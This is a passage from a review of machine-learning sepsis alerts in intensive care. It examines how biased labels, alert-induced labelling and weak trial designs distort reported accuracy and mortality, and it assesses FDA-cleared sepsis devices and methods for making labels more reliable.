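The difference in culture rates gives a rough idea of how much undertesting could contribute to the gap in sepsis incidence, which in Massachusetts is 1.2 points (3.3% versus 2.1%). In the matched Boston visits, Black patients had about 8% fewer blood cultures. If sepsis labels fell in proportion, an incidence of 3.3% would drop only to about 3.0%. The missing cultures amount to 0.9% of visits, so they would account for most of the gap if every one would have led to a sepsis label. But most patients who have a culture don't have sepsis, so it is very unlikely that every one would have. Age and the mix of visits probably matter more, but neither study of the Epic model reports incidence adjusted for them.

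The model's AUROC was also higher for Black than for White patients under SEP-1 (0.96 against 0.93) and ASE (0.89 against 0.84). But using several definitions doesn't solve the problem, because all three require some sign that a doctor suspected an infection and so can miss the same patients.

Wong and colleagues also audited the model for fairness by comparing its accuracy across groups defined by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy was closely related to each group's recorded sepsis rate. Such an audit can show that a model works badly for a group whose labels are correct, but it can't detect sepsis cases missing from the labels because it counts those patients as not having sepsis.

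A model can still learn these differences when race is removed from its inputs. In *Bias in vital signs* (2025), a model predicted patients' recorded ethnicity from heart rate, breathing rate and oxygen saturation. Its AUROC was 0.72 when oxygen saturation was measured by oximeter and 0.60 when it was measured in arterial blood, so the oximeter's error carries information about ethnicity.

Even a chart review of unlabelled patients may find missed sepsis cases less reliably in some groups than in others. Patients who had no culture and few blood tests have less information in their charts, so reviewers are likely to miss more infections in the less-tested groups that the review is meant to check.

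## What has happened when models were put to use?

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone sees it, believes it and acts sooner than they otherwise would have. Silent tests, such as the Massachusetts study of the second Epic model, can't show whether that happens. Finding out requires giving staff the alerts and following the patients, which few studies have done in intensive care.

### A small trial in San Francisco

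The main ICU trial of a machine-learning alert had 142 patients. The review *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* credits it to Shimabukuro and colleagues, who published it in 2017. For three months, two ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco, randomly assigned every adult patient to the usual alert system, either alone or with an algorithm from the company Dascena. The usual system was a set of rules based on SIRS signs and organ dysfunction. The algorithm scored each patient every hour from 0 to 100, using age, vital signs and any available laboratory results. A score above 80 triggered a phone call to the nurse in charge, who checked the patient for signs of infection and called a doctor if necessary.

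| | Usual alerts | Usual alerts plus algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 75 | 67 |
| Average hospital stay | 13.0 days | 10.3 days |
| Died in hospital | 16 (21.3%) | 6 (9.0%) |
| Had a blood culture | 30 (40%) | 22 (33%) |
| Received antibiotics | 39 (52%) | 31 (46%) |

On average, patients in the algorithm group received antibiotics 2.8 hours earlier. The difference in deaths is very large for an intervention that consisted of a phone call to a nurse, but it rests on only 22 deaths. If three fewer patients had died in the control group and three more in the algorithm group, the death rates would have been 17% and 13%. The trial also used one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. Its p-value for length of stay, the main outcome, was 0.042. The usual two-sided test would give about 0.084, above the customary limit of 0.05.

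Another reason for doubt is that, among patients with no billing code for sepsis, the death rate in the second group was less than half that in the first. Among patients with a code, 40.0% died in the first group and 13.6% in the second, which works out at 8 of 20 and 3 of 22. That leaves 8 deaths among the 55 patients without a code in the first group (15%) and 3 among the 45 in the second (7%). Early treatment may have prevented sepsis in a few of these patients, but chance seems a more likely explanation. The researchers could not rule out that the alerts worked by drawing attention to high-risk patients in general.

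The algorithm also had a reported AUROC of 0.95 for detecting severe sepsis. The label for severe sepsis required two SIRS signs and two signs of organ dysfunction in the same hour, but no evidence of infection. The algorithm could partly recompute this label because its inputs included heart rate, breathing rate and temperature, which are three of the four SIRS signs.

Two earlier randomised trials tested simpler, rule-based alerts in ICUs. Hooper and colleagues (2012) found no reduction in length of stay or time to treatment. Semler and colleagues (2015) found no significant difference in time to treatment, and clinicians made little use of the tool.

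### NAVOY Sepsis in Malmö

NAVOY Sepsis, an algorithm from the Swedish company AlgoDx, uses four hours of vital signs, blood gases and laboratory results to predict sepsis in the ICU. *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients* (2024) describes a trial of 304 patients at a university hospital in Malmö, Sweden, between December 2020 and September 2021. The researchers randomly assigned patients to active alerts or to standard care, where the algorithm ran silently. The algorithm predicted sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, three hours before onset with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78%. At those rates, about 29% of positive predictions would be correct in an ICU where one patient in ten develops sepsis.

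The trial was randomised, but it was designed to measure the model's accuracy rather than its benefit to patients. Its registration on MedPath, a clinical trials database, lists the outcomes as accuracy, sensitivity and specificity in the silent group, because it was "not possible to assess these" where staff saw the alerts. The accuracy figures therefore come from only about half of the patients. In an earlier conference abstract, Sjövall and Persson (2022) called the study the largest clinical trial of a machine-learning sepsis predictor until then and the first to validate one against Sepsis-3.

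AlgoDx has also run a larger study, with a target of 1,000 adult ICU patients, which the trial tracker Syfrah lists as completed. The algorithm was run on patients' records in a simulated environment, so this study too can measure accuracy but not whether alerts help patients.

### Larger studies, mostly outside intensive care

Much larger studies have looked at deaths, but mainly in emergency departments and on ordinary wards:

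- **TREWS** is a machine-learning system now sold by the company Bayesian Health. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied its use at five American hospitals.
- **COMPOSER** is a neural network that alerts nurses. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival*, studied it at two emergency departments in San Diego.
- **SCREEN** tested an alert based on qSOFA, the quick bedside score, rather than machine learning. Arabi and colleagues (2024) ran it on 45 wards at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia.

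| Study | Design | Patients counted | Reported difference in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREWS | Prompt responses to alerts compared with late or absent ones | Patients with sepsis | 18% lower |
| COMPOSER | Before and after | 6,217 patients with sepsis | 17% lower |
| SCREEN | Wards switched on alerts in random order | All patients, about 60,000 | 15% lower |

The evidence behind these three similar results is not equally strong. In the TREWS study, Medical Device Network reports, patients were 18% less likely to die when doctors responded to the alerts in time. But nobody assigned the doctors to respond promptly or late. A doctor may confirm an alert quickly when the patient has an obvious, treatable infection, and hesitate when the patient has several illnesses and the cause is unclear. The second patient may be more likely to die regardless of how fast the doctor responds. Adjusting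 for recorded differences between patients helps, but the record may not show why the doctor hesitated.

The COMPOSER study compared septic patients from before and after the hospitals introduced the alert, between January 2021 and April 2023. The death rate afterwards was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected. Other changes over those years, including the course of the COVID-19 pandemic, could have contributed to the difference.

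SCREEN provides the strongest evidence of the three. Each ward began without visible alerts and switched them on at a randomly chosen time, so the researchers could compare wards with and without alerts over the same months. They still had to adjust for changes over time, because more wards had alerts later in the trial. The result supports electronic screening on wards, but it doesn't show that a more complex model would do better, or that either would help in an ICU, where staff already watch patients closely.

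*Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* describes a before-and-after study in an ICU, a step-down unit and ordinary wards. McCoy and Das compared 407 patients from before an algorithm was introduced with 921 from afterwards. They measured deaths, length of stay and readmissions related to sepsis, so their results, like those for COMPOSER, depend on which patients the hospital counted as septic.

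Randomised evidence on whether machine-learning alerts save lives in intensive care therefore comes mainly from the 142 patients in San Francisco.

### Alerts can create their own labels

Suppose a patient with heart failure and worsening kidney function triggers an alert. The doctor doubts that it is sepsis but takes a blood culture and starts an antibiotic to be safe. A program that applies Sepsis-3 later finds the culture, the antibiotic and a rise in SOFA score, and labels the patient septic. The alert counts as correct, although the patient would not have been labelled septic without it.

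An alert that prompts doctors to take cultures and start antibiotics can considerably inflate a model's measured accuracy. Suppose 20 of every 100 flagged ICU patients would have been labelled septic without the alert. If the alert leads doctors to take cultures and start antibiotics in 30 of the other 80, and two-thirds of those 30 have enough SOFA points, as in the Boston data, another 20 patients are labelled septic. The measured PPV doubles from 20% to 40%, although the model has not improved. ASE's four-day antibiotic rule would remove many of these cases.

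The opposite error can also occur, when an alert leads to treatment that stops an infection before the patient's organs fail. The SOFA score then never rises, so the program records a false alarm. The San Francisco researchers gave this as their reason for not tracking the algorithm's accuracy during the trial. A hospital that sees only the final labels can't tell how many of its apparent false alarms were alerts that prevented organ failure.

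In the San Francisco trial, patients in the algorithm group were slightly less likely to have a culture or receive antibiotics, so alerts do not always lead to more testing and treatment. But the trial was too small to settle the question, and its control group also had alerts. Any effect of alerts on testing and treatment matters most when a hospital retrains a model on records made while alerts were active, because the new model then learns partly from cases that the old model's alerts created.

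The Malmö trial avoided the problem by measuring accuracy only in patients whose alerts were hidden. This works as long as staff treat those patients as they would have without the algorithm. In a shared ICU, an alert for one patient could make a nurse more watchful of the others, but probably much less than alerts about them would.

### A lower death rate with no lives saved

Alerts can also change the death rate among septic patients by changing which patients are labelled septic. Suppose an ICU treats 1,000 patients a year and labels 100 of them septic. A new alert then prompts doctors to investigate and treat 50 more patients, most of them only mildly ill, and these 50 now meet the definition of sepsis too. Four of them die, as many as would have died without the alert.

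| | Before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patients labelled septic | 100 | 150 |
| Deaths among them | 20 (20%) | 24 (16%) |
| Patients not labelled septic | 900 | 850 |
| Deaths among them | 45 (5.0%) | 41 (4.8%) |
| All deaths | 65 (6.5%) | 65 (6.5%) |

Relabelling 50 patients as septic lowers the death rate among septic patients by a fifth and also lowers the rate among everyone else, although the same number of people die. Both rates fall because the death rate among those 50 patients is 8%, which is lower than that of the original septic group but higher than that of the other patients.

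The reported death rate among septic patients fell from about 11% to 9% with COMPOSER. Adding 20 mild cases, none of them fatal, for every 100 existing ones would produce the same fall. A change of this size is plausible, since the spread of sepsis billing codes to milder cases in American hospitals probably had a similar effect. That doesn't mean it happened in San Diego, but it is hard to rule out in a study that counts only septic patients. Adjusting for age and severity removes some of the difference, provided the records capture how the added patients differ from the rest.

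The TREWS comparison could have a similar problem, even though every patient in it had an alert. If a doctor responds to an alert by treating a mildly ill patient, the treatment may help that patient qualify as septic. A similar patient whose doctor ignores the alert may recover untreated and never enter the comparison. The prompt group would then contain more mild cases.

Counting deaths among all patients avoids this, because a new label can't move anyone into or out of the total. In the example, the overall death rate stays at 6.5%. A before-and-after study can also count all patients, but other changes over time, such as new treatments or a different mix of patients, can still affect its results. Randomisation deals with those changes, but only if the researchers keep everyone they randomised in the analysis. If they compared deaths only among patients labelled septic, the labelling problem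 would return, because the alerts would affect the labels in just one group. SCREEN and the San Francisco trial both counted all their patients.

This means trials need to be much larger. If an alert reduced deaths among the 100 septic patients in the example from 20 to 16, the overall death rate would fall only from 6.5% to 6.1%. A trial would need about 58,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. SCREEN included about 60,000 patients in total, and an ICU trial of the required size would need many hospitals.

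### What US regulators have cleared

Hospitals were using sepsis software long before regulators reviewed any of it. In 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clarified that software giving a risk score or probability for a condition should be regulated as a medical device, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. Since then, the FDA has authorised at least three products relevant to sepsis, which had undergone very different amounts of testing.

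| Product and date of FDA decision | What it does | Patients in the clinical test | Reference standard | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis ImmunoScore, April 2024 | Gives one risk score after a doctor suspects sepsis | 746 patients with a blood culture order | Three physicians applying Sepsis-3 to the full record | Not validated |
| NAVOYCDS, July 2024 | Calculates qSOFA | None | None | No specific ICU claim |
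| Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device, April 2026 | Monitors patients continuously | 7,732 visits to four hospitals | Computer screening, then physician review | Covered, but no separate results |

Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by the Chicago company Prenosis, was the first such tool the FDA authorised. The FDA's April 2024 order limits its use to adults whose doctor already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, so it can't warn of sepsis that nobody suspects. The tool combines up to 22 measurements, including procalcitonin and C-reactive protein, to estimate the risk that the patient has sepsis or will develop it within 24 hours.

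The FDA's decision summary, which the regulatory consultancy Innolitics reproduces as *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, describes a stricter reference standard than a computed label. Three physicians judged whether each patient had an infection, whether organs were failing and whether the infection was the cause. The score had an AUROC of 0.81 against the majority verdict. Sepsis was present in 3% of patients in the lowest risk category and 70% in the highest.

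The physicians worked at the hospitals that had treated the patients, so the company checked for bias by having physicians from other hospitals review 70 of the cases again. They reached the same verdict in 68. That is much better agreement than most studies of individual doctors have found, perhaps because each verdict combined three opinions under a fixed procedure.

In a dataset from several hospitals described in the summary, about half of the non-septic patients who had a blood culture received antibiotics within three hours. Those who did would all meet the infection part of Sepsis-3, one of the usual labels.

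**NAVOYCDS** is easy to confuse with NAVOY Sepsis, the algorithm tested in Malmö. In April 2023, AlgoDx (2023) announced that the FDA had accepted its application for NAVOY Sepsis, the ICU predictor, for review. The FDA's clearance letter of July 2024 is for NAVOYCDS, which is only a qSOFA calculator. The FDA cleared it as a type of patient monitor and required no clinical testing. The clearance is therefore no evidence that the NAVOY Sepsis algorithm works.

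**Bayesian Health's device** covers all adults in acute care, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. On 12 May, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the device was the first continuous AI sepsis monitor to be cleared. To obtain clearance, the company had to show that the device was substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It chose Sepsis ImmunoScore for the comparison, which does not monitor patients continuously and has not been validated in intensive care.

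The FDA's 2026 clearance documents describe a test on consecutive visits to emergency departments, wards and ICUs. A program first set aside visits with no signs of infection and related organ dysfunction. Physicians then reviewed the rest without seeing the program's result, and also checked a sample of those it had set aside. They found sepsis in 233 visits, or 3%. This procedure can find infections that the treating doctors missed if the record contains enough signs for the program to send the case to the reviewing physicians.

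The device flagged 185 of the 233 septic visits, a sensitivity of 79.4%, with a plausible range of 74.2% to 84.6%. It missed the company's target, which was a range entirely above 80%. It met the same target for visits without sepsis, 89.5% of which it did not flag. The FDA cleared the device based on its overall performance, including the accuracy of individual flags. Of 1,895 flags, 221 were correct, a positive predictive value of 11.7%, or between seven and eight false flags for each correct one.

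A flag counted as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after onset. The test therefore provides little support for the company's claim that the device detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it (reported in CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*). The device's 115 inputs also include medications, procedures and requests for specialist advice, any of which could reflect a doctor's suspicion. The FDA's summary does not include the number of correct flags that came before the first culture or antibiotic order.

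The summary gives no separate accuracy figures for the ICU either. Since sepsis was present in only 3% of visits, most of the patients were probably much easier to classify than people in intensive care. A hospital may use the device in its ICU, but it can't tell from the summary how many cases the device would miss there or how many patients it would wrongly flag.

For this type of software, the FDA requires a clinically justified reference standard and a description of how reviewers reached their decisions. It does not require a trial showing that patients live longer or receive better care. Manufacturers must also monitor performance once the product is on sale. If they do this with labels computed from hospital records, some cases that appear to confirm an alert may have been labelled as sepsis only because of the alert.

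## How can labels and cohorts be made more reliable?

Four studies that applied Sepsis-3 to MIMIC-III reported sepsis in 11.3%, 23.9%, 25.4% and 49.1% of patients. Bennett, Plečko and colleagues (2023) collected these figures in *ricu* and concluded that different exclusions explain some of the range, and that differences in labelling code must also explain a good deal of it. Researchers can remove the differences in code by sharing their code. Finding out which patients really had sepsis is harder and usually means reading charts.

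### Shared code and benchmarks

The simplest remedy is to publish the script that labels the patients in one database, as Johnson did for MIMIC-III. His script comes with the resulting list of patients, so another team can start from the same labels or change one rule and see how the results change. The MIMIC code repository is a larger public collection of such scripts for the Boston databases.

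These scripts don't work on other databases, which store the same measurements under different names and in different units. The R package ricu handles this with a dictionary of 119 clinical concepts, such as heart rate and lactate. For each concept, the dictionary specifies where to find the data in up to five databases, which units to use and, often, which values to reject as impossible. Researchers can often rerun an analysis written for the Boston data on the Amsterdam data by changing little more than the name of the database. The software is free and runs on a laptop, but researchers have to apply for access to each database.

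A shared tool can also spread mistakes. If a patient has several readings in one hour, ricu takes the median by default. This is sensible for heart rate, but it understates the insulin dose when a nurse gives insulin twice in an hour, so the user has to ask for the sum instead. A user who overlooks such a setting repeats the error in every database.

The common rule of treating repeated antibiotics as a sign of suspected infection can also fail because of a hospital's prescribing habits. To prevent infection, the Amsterdam hospital gives the antibiotic cefotaxime, in 16 doses over four days, to everyone it expects to stay in intensive care for at least a day or two. The rule would count nearly all of these patients as having a suspected infection. When doctors there do suspect an infection, they switch to a related drug, ceftriaxone. *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* (Edinburgh, Eglen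 and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses code that ignores cefotaxime for the first four days and looks for a step up in treatment.

Their code labelled 6,433 of 20,091 first admissions as septic around the time of arrival. The database's existing script, which relied on the admission form, the diagnosis and early treatment, labelled 2,952, and only 2,114 patients had both labels. The comparison did not include chart review, so it doesn't show which label was more accurate.

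A benchmark standardises patient selection and the prediction task as well as the label. This matters because Moor and colleagues found sepsis in 37% of their patients from the Swiss database, while *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* reports 6.6% for the same database. *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (YAIB, 2023) builds on ricu and provides ready-made cohorts, labels and training code for several databases. Its results for MIMIC-IV show that changing the sepsis definition changes both AUROC and AUPRC.

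Researchers still use YAIB, but it makes results comparable only among the studies that use it. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) reports lower accuracy in predicting death than similar studies and notes that data preparation and cohort definitions vary. *MIMIC-Sepsis* also provides a fixed cohort, but everyone in it has sepsis, so researchers can't use it to test how well a model separates septic patients from others.

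Two models tested with the same faulty labelling rule can be compared, but the worse model may score higher. Suppose a rule labels 100 patients septic and 25 of them have no infection, as in the Swedish study of sepsis mimics. Assume also that the rule misses no septic patients.

| | Infected patients flagged (of 75) | Uninfected patients flagged (of 25) | Measured sensitivity | True sensitivity |
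|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 5 | 65% | 80% |
| Model B | 54 | 20 | 74% | 72% |

Model A finds more sepsis and raises fewer false alarms, but the benchmark ranks model B first. The benchmark's labelling rule counts patients with heart failure and other conditions that resemble sepsis as septic, and model B flags more of them. Sharing the code doesn't reveal this error, but it lets other researchers inspect the rule and correct it.

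### Reading the charts

A review panel can judge whether an infection caused the organ failure, which no computed rule does. Doctors often disagree about this, so two or three people usually review each case independently, and the panel settles any differences by vote or discussion. The panels used for Sepsis ImmunoScore suggest that this process can produce fairly consistent answers.

The drawback of having doctors review records is the time it takes. If three doctors each spent 15 minutes on each of the 40,336 records in the PhysioNet Challenge, the work would take about 30,000 hours, or 15 years for one person working full time.

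Reviewing a sample of stays takes much less work than reviewing all of them. Suppose a rule labels 1,000 of 10,000 stays septic. Doctors review 200 of the labelled stays and confirm 150, then review 300 of the unlabelled stays and find 3 missed cases. Scaled up to all 10,000 stays, this gives 750 correct labels and 90 missed cases, so the rule has a positive predictive value of 75% and a sensitivity of about 89%. But because the review found only three missed cases, the plausible range for the total runs from about 20 to 260, which puts the sensitivity anywhere between 74% and 98%. A study therefore needs to review many unlabelled stays. Preferably, it should include extra stays with organ failure but no culture, and weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

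Language models could make chart review cheaper. Hospitals already spend heavily on the 63-step chart review for SEP-1, Medicare's sepsis measure. HospiMedica's *AI system enables real time sepsis quality assessment and improves adherence* describes a language model at UC San Diego Health that scans hundreds of charts and produces findings within seconds, often while patients are still being treated. Managers in the emergency department check the findings before passing them on. This is good evidence that a model can take over much of the clerical work, but applying SEP-1 is easier than deciding why a patient's kidneys failed.

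Agreement with doctors depends on what the model has to extract. CIDRAP's *Study highlights potential use of artificial intelligence to aid in sepsis diagnosis* describes a model that extracted signs and symptoms from the admission notes of 93,674 patients. It was 99.3% accurate when compared with a physician's reading of 303 notes. But most symptoms are absent from any given note, so a program that found nothing would also be highly accurate. The model found 69.7% of the signs and symptoms the physician found, and 68.4% of those it reported were correct.

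Dating events seems to be easier. In *Reconstructing Sepsis Trajectories from Clinical Case Reports using LLMs*, GPT-5 recovered 93% of the clinical findings that physicians had marked and put pairs of events in the right order about 97% of the time. Llama 3.3, a smaller open model, recovered 76% of the findings and ordered 91% of the pairs correctly. However, a language model can only date events that somebody wrote down, so it will miss infections that nobody noticed.

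*AI spots sepsis early using less data* (Yesil, 2026) describes a preprint on STRIDE, a sepsis warning model. To label the training data, its developers took billing codes from 356,610 hospital visits and had a language model correct them using discharge summaries. The warning model used the first 8, 24 or 48 hours of each patient's data. The 8-hour version had an AUROC of 0.960 on the development data and 0.878 on a separate group of patients whom physicians had reviewed. In that second group, its specificity was 78.2% at a sensitivity of 80%.

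Yesil credits the improvement to cleaner data, but the article gives no figure for the same model trained on the original codes, so the improvement could have other causes. The article does compare observation periods, and 8 hours of data worked at least as well as 48. The claim that cleaner data "saves lives" is also unsupported, because the study did not test whether giving staff the alerts reduced deaths. The physicians' verdicts are still the most useful part of the work, because the developers would have reported 0.960 if they had tested the model only on their own labels.

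### Requiring two definitions to agree

If one definition is unreliable, researchers can combine it with another. *Evaluating the impact of common clinical confounders* (Chaganti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) combined Sepsis-3 with ASE for patients in MIMIC-IV who entered hospital through the emergency department. Of 96,992 patients with suitable laboratory data, 10,175 met Sepsis-3 and 6,704 met ASE, but only 5,308 met both. Those who met Sepsis-3 alone were more likely to have bleeding or chronic kidney, liver or clotting disorders, all of which can raise the SOFA score without an infection.

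Models trained on either label alone had an AUROC of 0.88, and the combined model reached 0.90. But the team judged the combined model against the combined labels, so some of the gain may come from an easier test. They also compared sensitivity and specificity among patients for whom the two labels agreed:

| Patients | Sepsis-3 model | ASE model | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82% / 80% | 83% / 82% | 84% / 80% |
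| Kidney disease | 90% / 46% | 84% / 60% | 90% / 48% |
| Bleeding or clotting disorder | 90% / 53% | 90% / 57% | 90% / 53% |
| Liver disease | 84% / 70% | 87% / 75% | 84% / 70% |

Each cell gives sensitivity, then specificity. Combining the definitions made almost no difference for patients with chronic disease, the group it was meant to help. The combined model still flagged about half of the patients who had kidney disease but not sepsis. The ASE model did better in patients with liver disease. In patients with kidney disease, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more sepsis cases.

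In this study of emergency admissions, 6,263 patients met exactly one definition, more than met both. That group may well be larger in an ICU, where more patients have failing organs. Hospitals can't leave these patients out as researchers can. Requiring the definitions to agree also doesn't help with infections nobody suspected. The models used a full day of data, some of which staff may have recorded after starting treatment.

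### Labels that express doubt

A label doesn't have to be yes or no. If chart reviewers confirm sepsis in 80% of labelled patients with pneumonia and 40% of those with heart failure, developers can use 0.8 and 0.4 as the labels. Training usually minimises this penalty:

Penalty = −[p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

Here p is the label and q is the model's prediction. The penalty is smallest when q equals p, so the model learns to predict lower probabilities for patients with heart failure. If both groups were labelled 1, training would not teach it to distinguish between them. The label probabilities depend on the accuracy of the chart review, though, and a small sample makes them unreliable for uncommon conditions.

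Another approach is to train on the ordinary labels and correct the predictions afterwards. Let *a* be the chance that the rule labels a patient without sepsis, and *b* the chance that it misses a patient with it. Then:

True risk = (predicted chance of a label − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With *a* at 0.10 and *b* at 0.20, a predicted chance of 0.45 becomes a true risk of 0.50. If the error rates are the same for everyone, this correction improves the predicted risks but keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. The rates surely differ among ICU patients. If *a* were 0.30 for patients with heart failure and 0.05 for patients with pneumonia, the same prediction of 0.45 would mean a risk of 0.30 for the first group and 0.53 for the second. Correcting each group separately would therefore change the order, but it requires a chart review large enough to estimate the error rates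 in each group.

Label errors in the test data also distort the measured accuracy. If the errors are random, then:

Measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − share of positive labels that are wrong − share of negative labels that are wrong)

If 25% of the positive labels and 2% of the negative ones are wrong at random, a model with a true AUROC of 0.85 would have a measured AUROC of only 0.76. But errors in sepsis labels are not random. Patients with conditions that resemble sepsis tend to get high scores from the model, so when they are wrongly labelled as septic, the measured AUROC can be too high. Finding out whether it is too high or too low requires reviewing a sample of charts.

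### Grouping patients without labels

Clustering programs group similar patients without using information about who had sepsis. Li, Riazi and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised clustering for sepsis identification in large-scale patient data*, applied eight of these programs to 3,660 ICU patients in Calgary, Canada. They started with 592 variables and condensed the useful ones into 55 combined measures. They then compared the two best-performing programs and chose the one with the more stable results. It produced 48 clusters.

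In 11 of the 48 clusters, at least half of the patients met ASE. These 11 clusters held 22% of all patients but 78% of those who met ASE. Two intensive care doctors, who did not know the ASE results, judged 10 clusters to be sepsis or septic shock, and 9 of these were among the 11. The pattern was similar in patients from the following year.

The 11 clusters also contained 209 patients who did not meet ASE, 73 of whom would have met a looser version. Li and colleagues take this to mean that strict thresholds miss milder cases. They may be right, but more patients in any group will meet a looser definition, whether or not they have sepsis.

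The clusters may also reflect severity more than infection. In the 11 clusters, 31% of the patients died, compared with 11% overall, and the doctors classed one cluster as drug abuse or overdose. The clusters also overlapped heavily. They were scored on a scale from −1 to 1, where a negative score means that patients are on average closer to another cluster than to their own. The chosen program scored −0.15, and all eight programs had negative scores.

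Clustering doesn't remove the influence of care decisions either, because the initial variables included diagnoses, medications and clinical management. The variables also covered the whole hospital stay, so the method can't give early warnings. The team designed it to count cases. Long (2026) warns in *Capturing clinical heterogeneity* that clusters in health records can reflect where the data came from rather than real differences between patients, and are hard to check without a definitive outcome. For now, clustering is probably most useful for choosing which charts to review, such as those of unlabelled patients who closely resemble labelled ones.

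### Predicting something else

A developer can also avoid the sepsis label by predicting its two parts separately. One model estimates the chance of a new infection, and the other estimates the chance that an organ's function will worsen. The doctor sees, for example, a 30% risk of infection and a 40% risk of kidney failure, and decides whether the two are connected. The separate risks are more informative than a single score, and a warning of kidney failure is useful even if the cause turns out to be a drug.

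Multiplying the two risks doesn't reliably give the risk of sepsis. The product, 12%, is the chance of having both infection and kidney failure only if the two are unrelated. Depending on how often they occur together, that chance could be anything from 0 to 30%, and even when both occur, the infection may not have caused the kidney failure. Organ failure is easier to label because it needs no judgement about infection, but infection remains as hard to label as before.

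A third option is to predict when a patient needs treatment, using clinicians' judgements like those that Weissman and colleagues collected. But a clinician has to judge every case, so labelling thousands of patients this way takes a lot of work.

Using outcomes such as death as labels avoids most disputes over definitions. Hospitals record death reliably, and death matters to patients in a way that a 2-point rise in SOFA may not. *MIMIC-Sepsis* uses death, length of stay and the onset of shock as targets for patients who already have sepsis.

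All these targets also depend on the care patients receive. A creatinine result exists only if someone orders the test. A label of shock usually means that a doctor has started a vasopressor, and Edinburgh and colleagues had to assume that doctors gave one only when it was needed to maintain blood pressure. Length of stay can depend on whether a ward has a free bed, and some deaths follow a decision to stop treatment.

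Good treatment can also make an infection look less dangerous than it is. Suppose an infection kills 40% of patients without prompt antibiotics and 10% with them. At a hospital that always treats it promptly, a model trained to predict death will predict a 10% risk. If staff took that low score as a reason to wait, more patients would die. Predicting the risk without treatment requires assumptions about how similar patients would have fared untreated, and this hospital has no untreated patients to learn from.

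The objection is right, but it applies to some targets more than others. Doctors have far more influence over whether a patient gets a culture than over whether a platelet count taken every morning falls by half. A research study could remove much of doctors' influence over who gets tested by testing every patient on a fixed schedule, but this would require many extra tests, and cultures would still miss some infections.

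### What a study should report

Farooq, in *stratum-eval*, uses a checklist based on TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guidance by Collins and colleagues on reporting clinical prediction models. The guidance covers models for any disease, so it doesn't ask for most of the details that matter for sepsis. This list adds them under the topics where they fit best:

| What to report | TRIPOD+AI topic |
|---|---|
| The sepsis definition, SOFA version, baseline, time windows and onset rule | Outcome |
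| How many labelled and unlabelled patients were reviewed, by whom, and how often the reviewers agreed | Outcome |
| The number of patients removed by each exclusion, and how many already had sepsis | Participants |
| Whether sepsis alerts were active when the data were recorded | Data |
| Any orders, treatments or label-defining measurements among the inputs | Predictors |
| How the label and the model each handle missing tests | Missing data |
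| The share of patients with sepsis before and after any resampling | Class imbalance |
| Which scores count, and the end point for patients without sepsis | Analytical methods |
| Accuracy before the first sign of clinical suspicion, and under a second definition | Model performance |
| PPV and the number of alerts per patient per day at the chosen threshold | Model performance |
| Rates of cultures and antibiotics in each patient group, alongside accuracy | Fairness |
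| The code that selects the patients and builds the labels | Code sharing |
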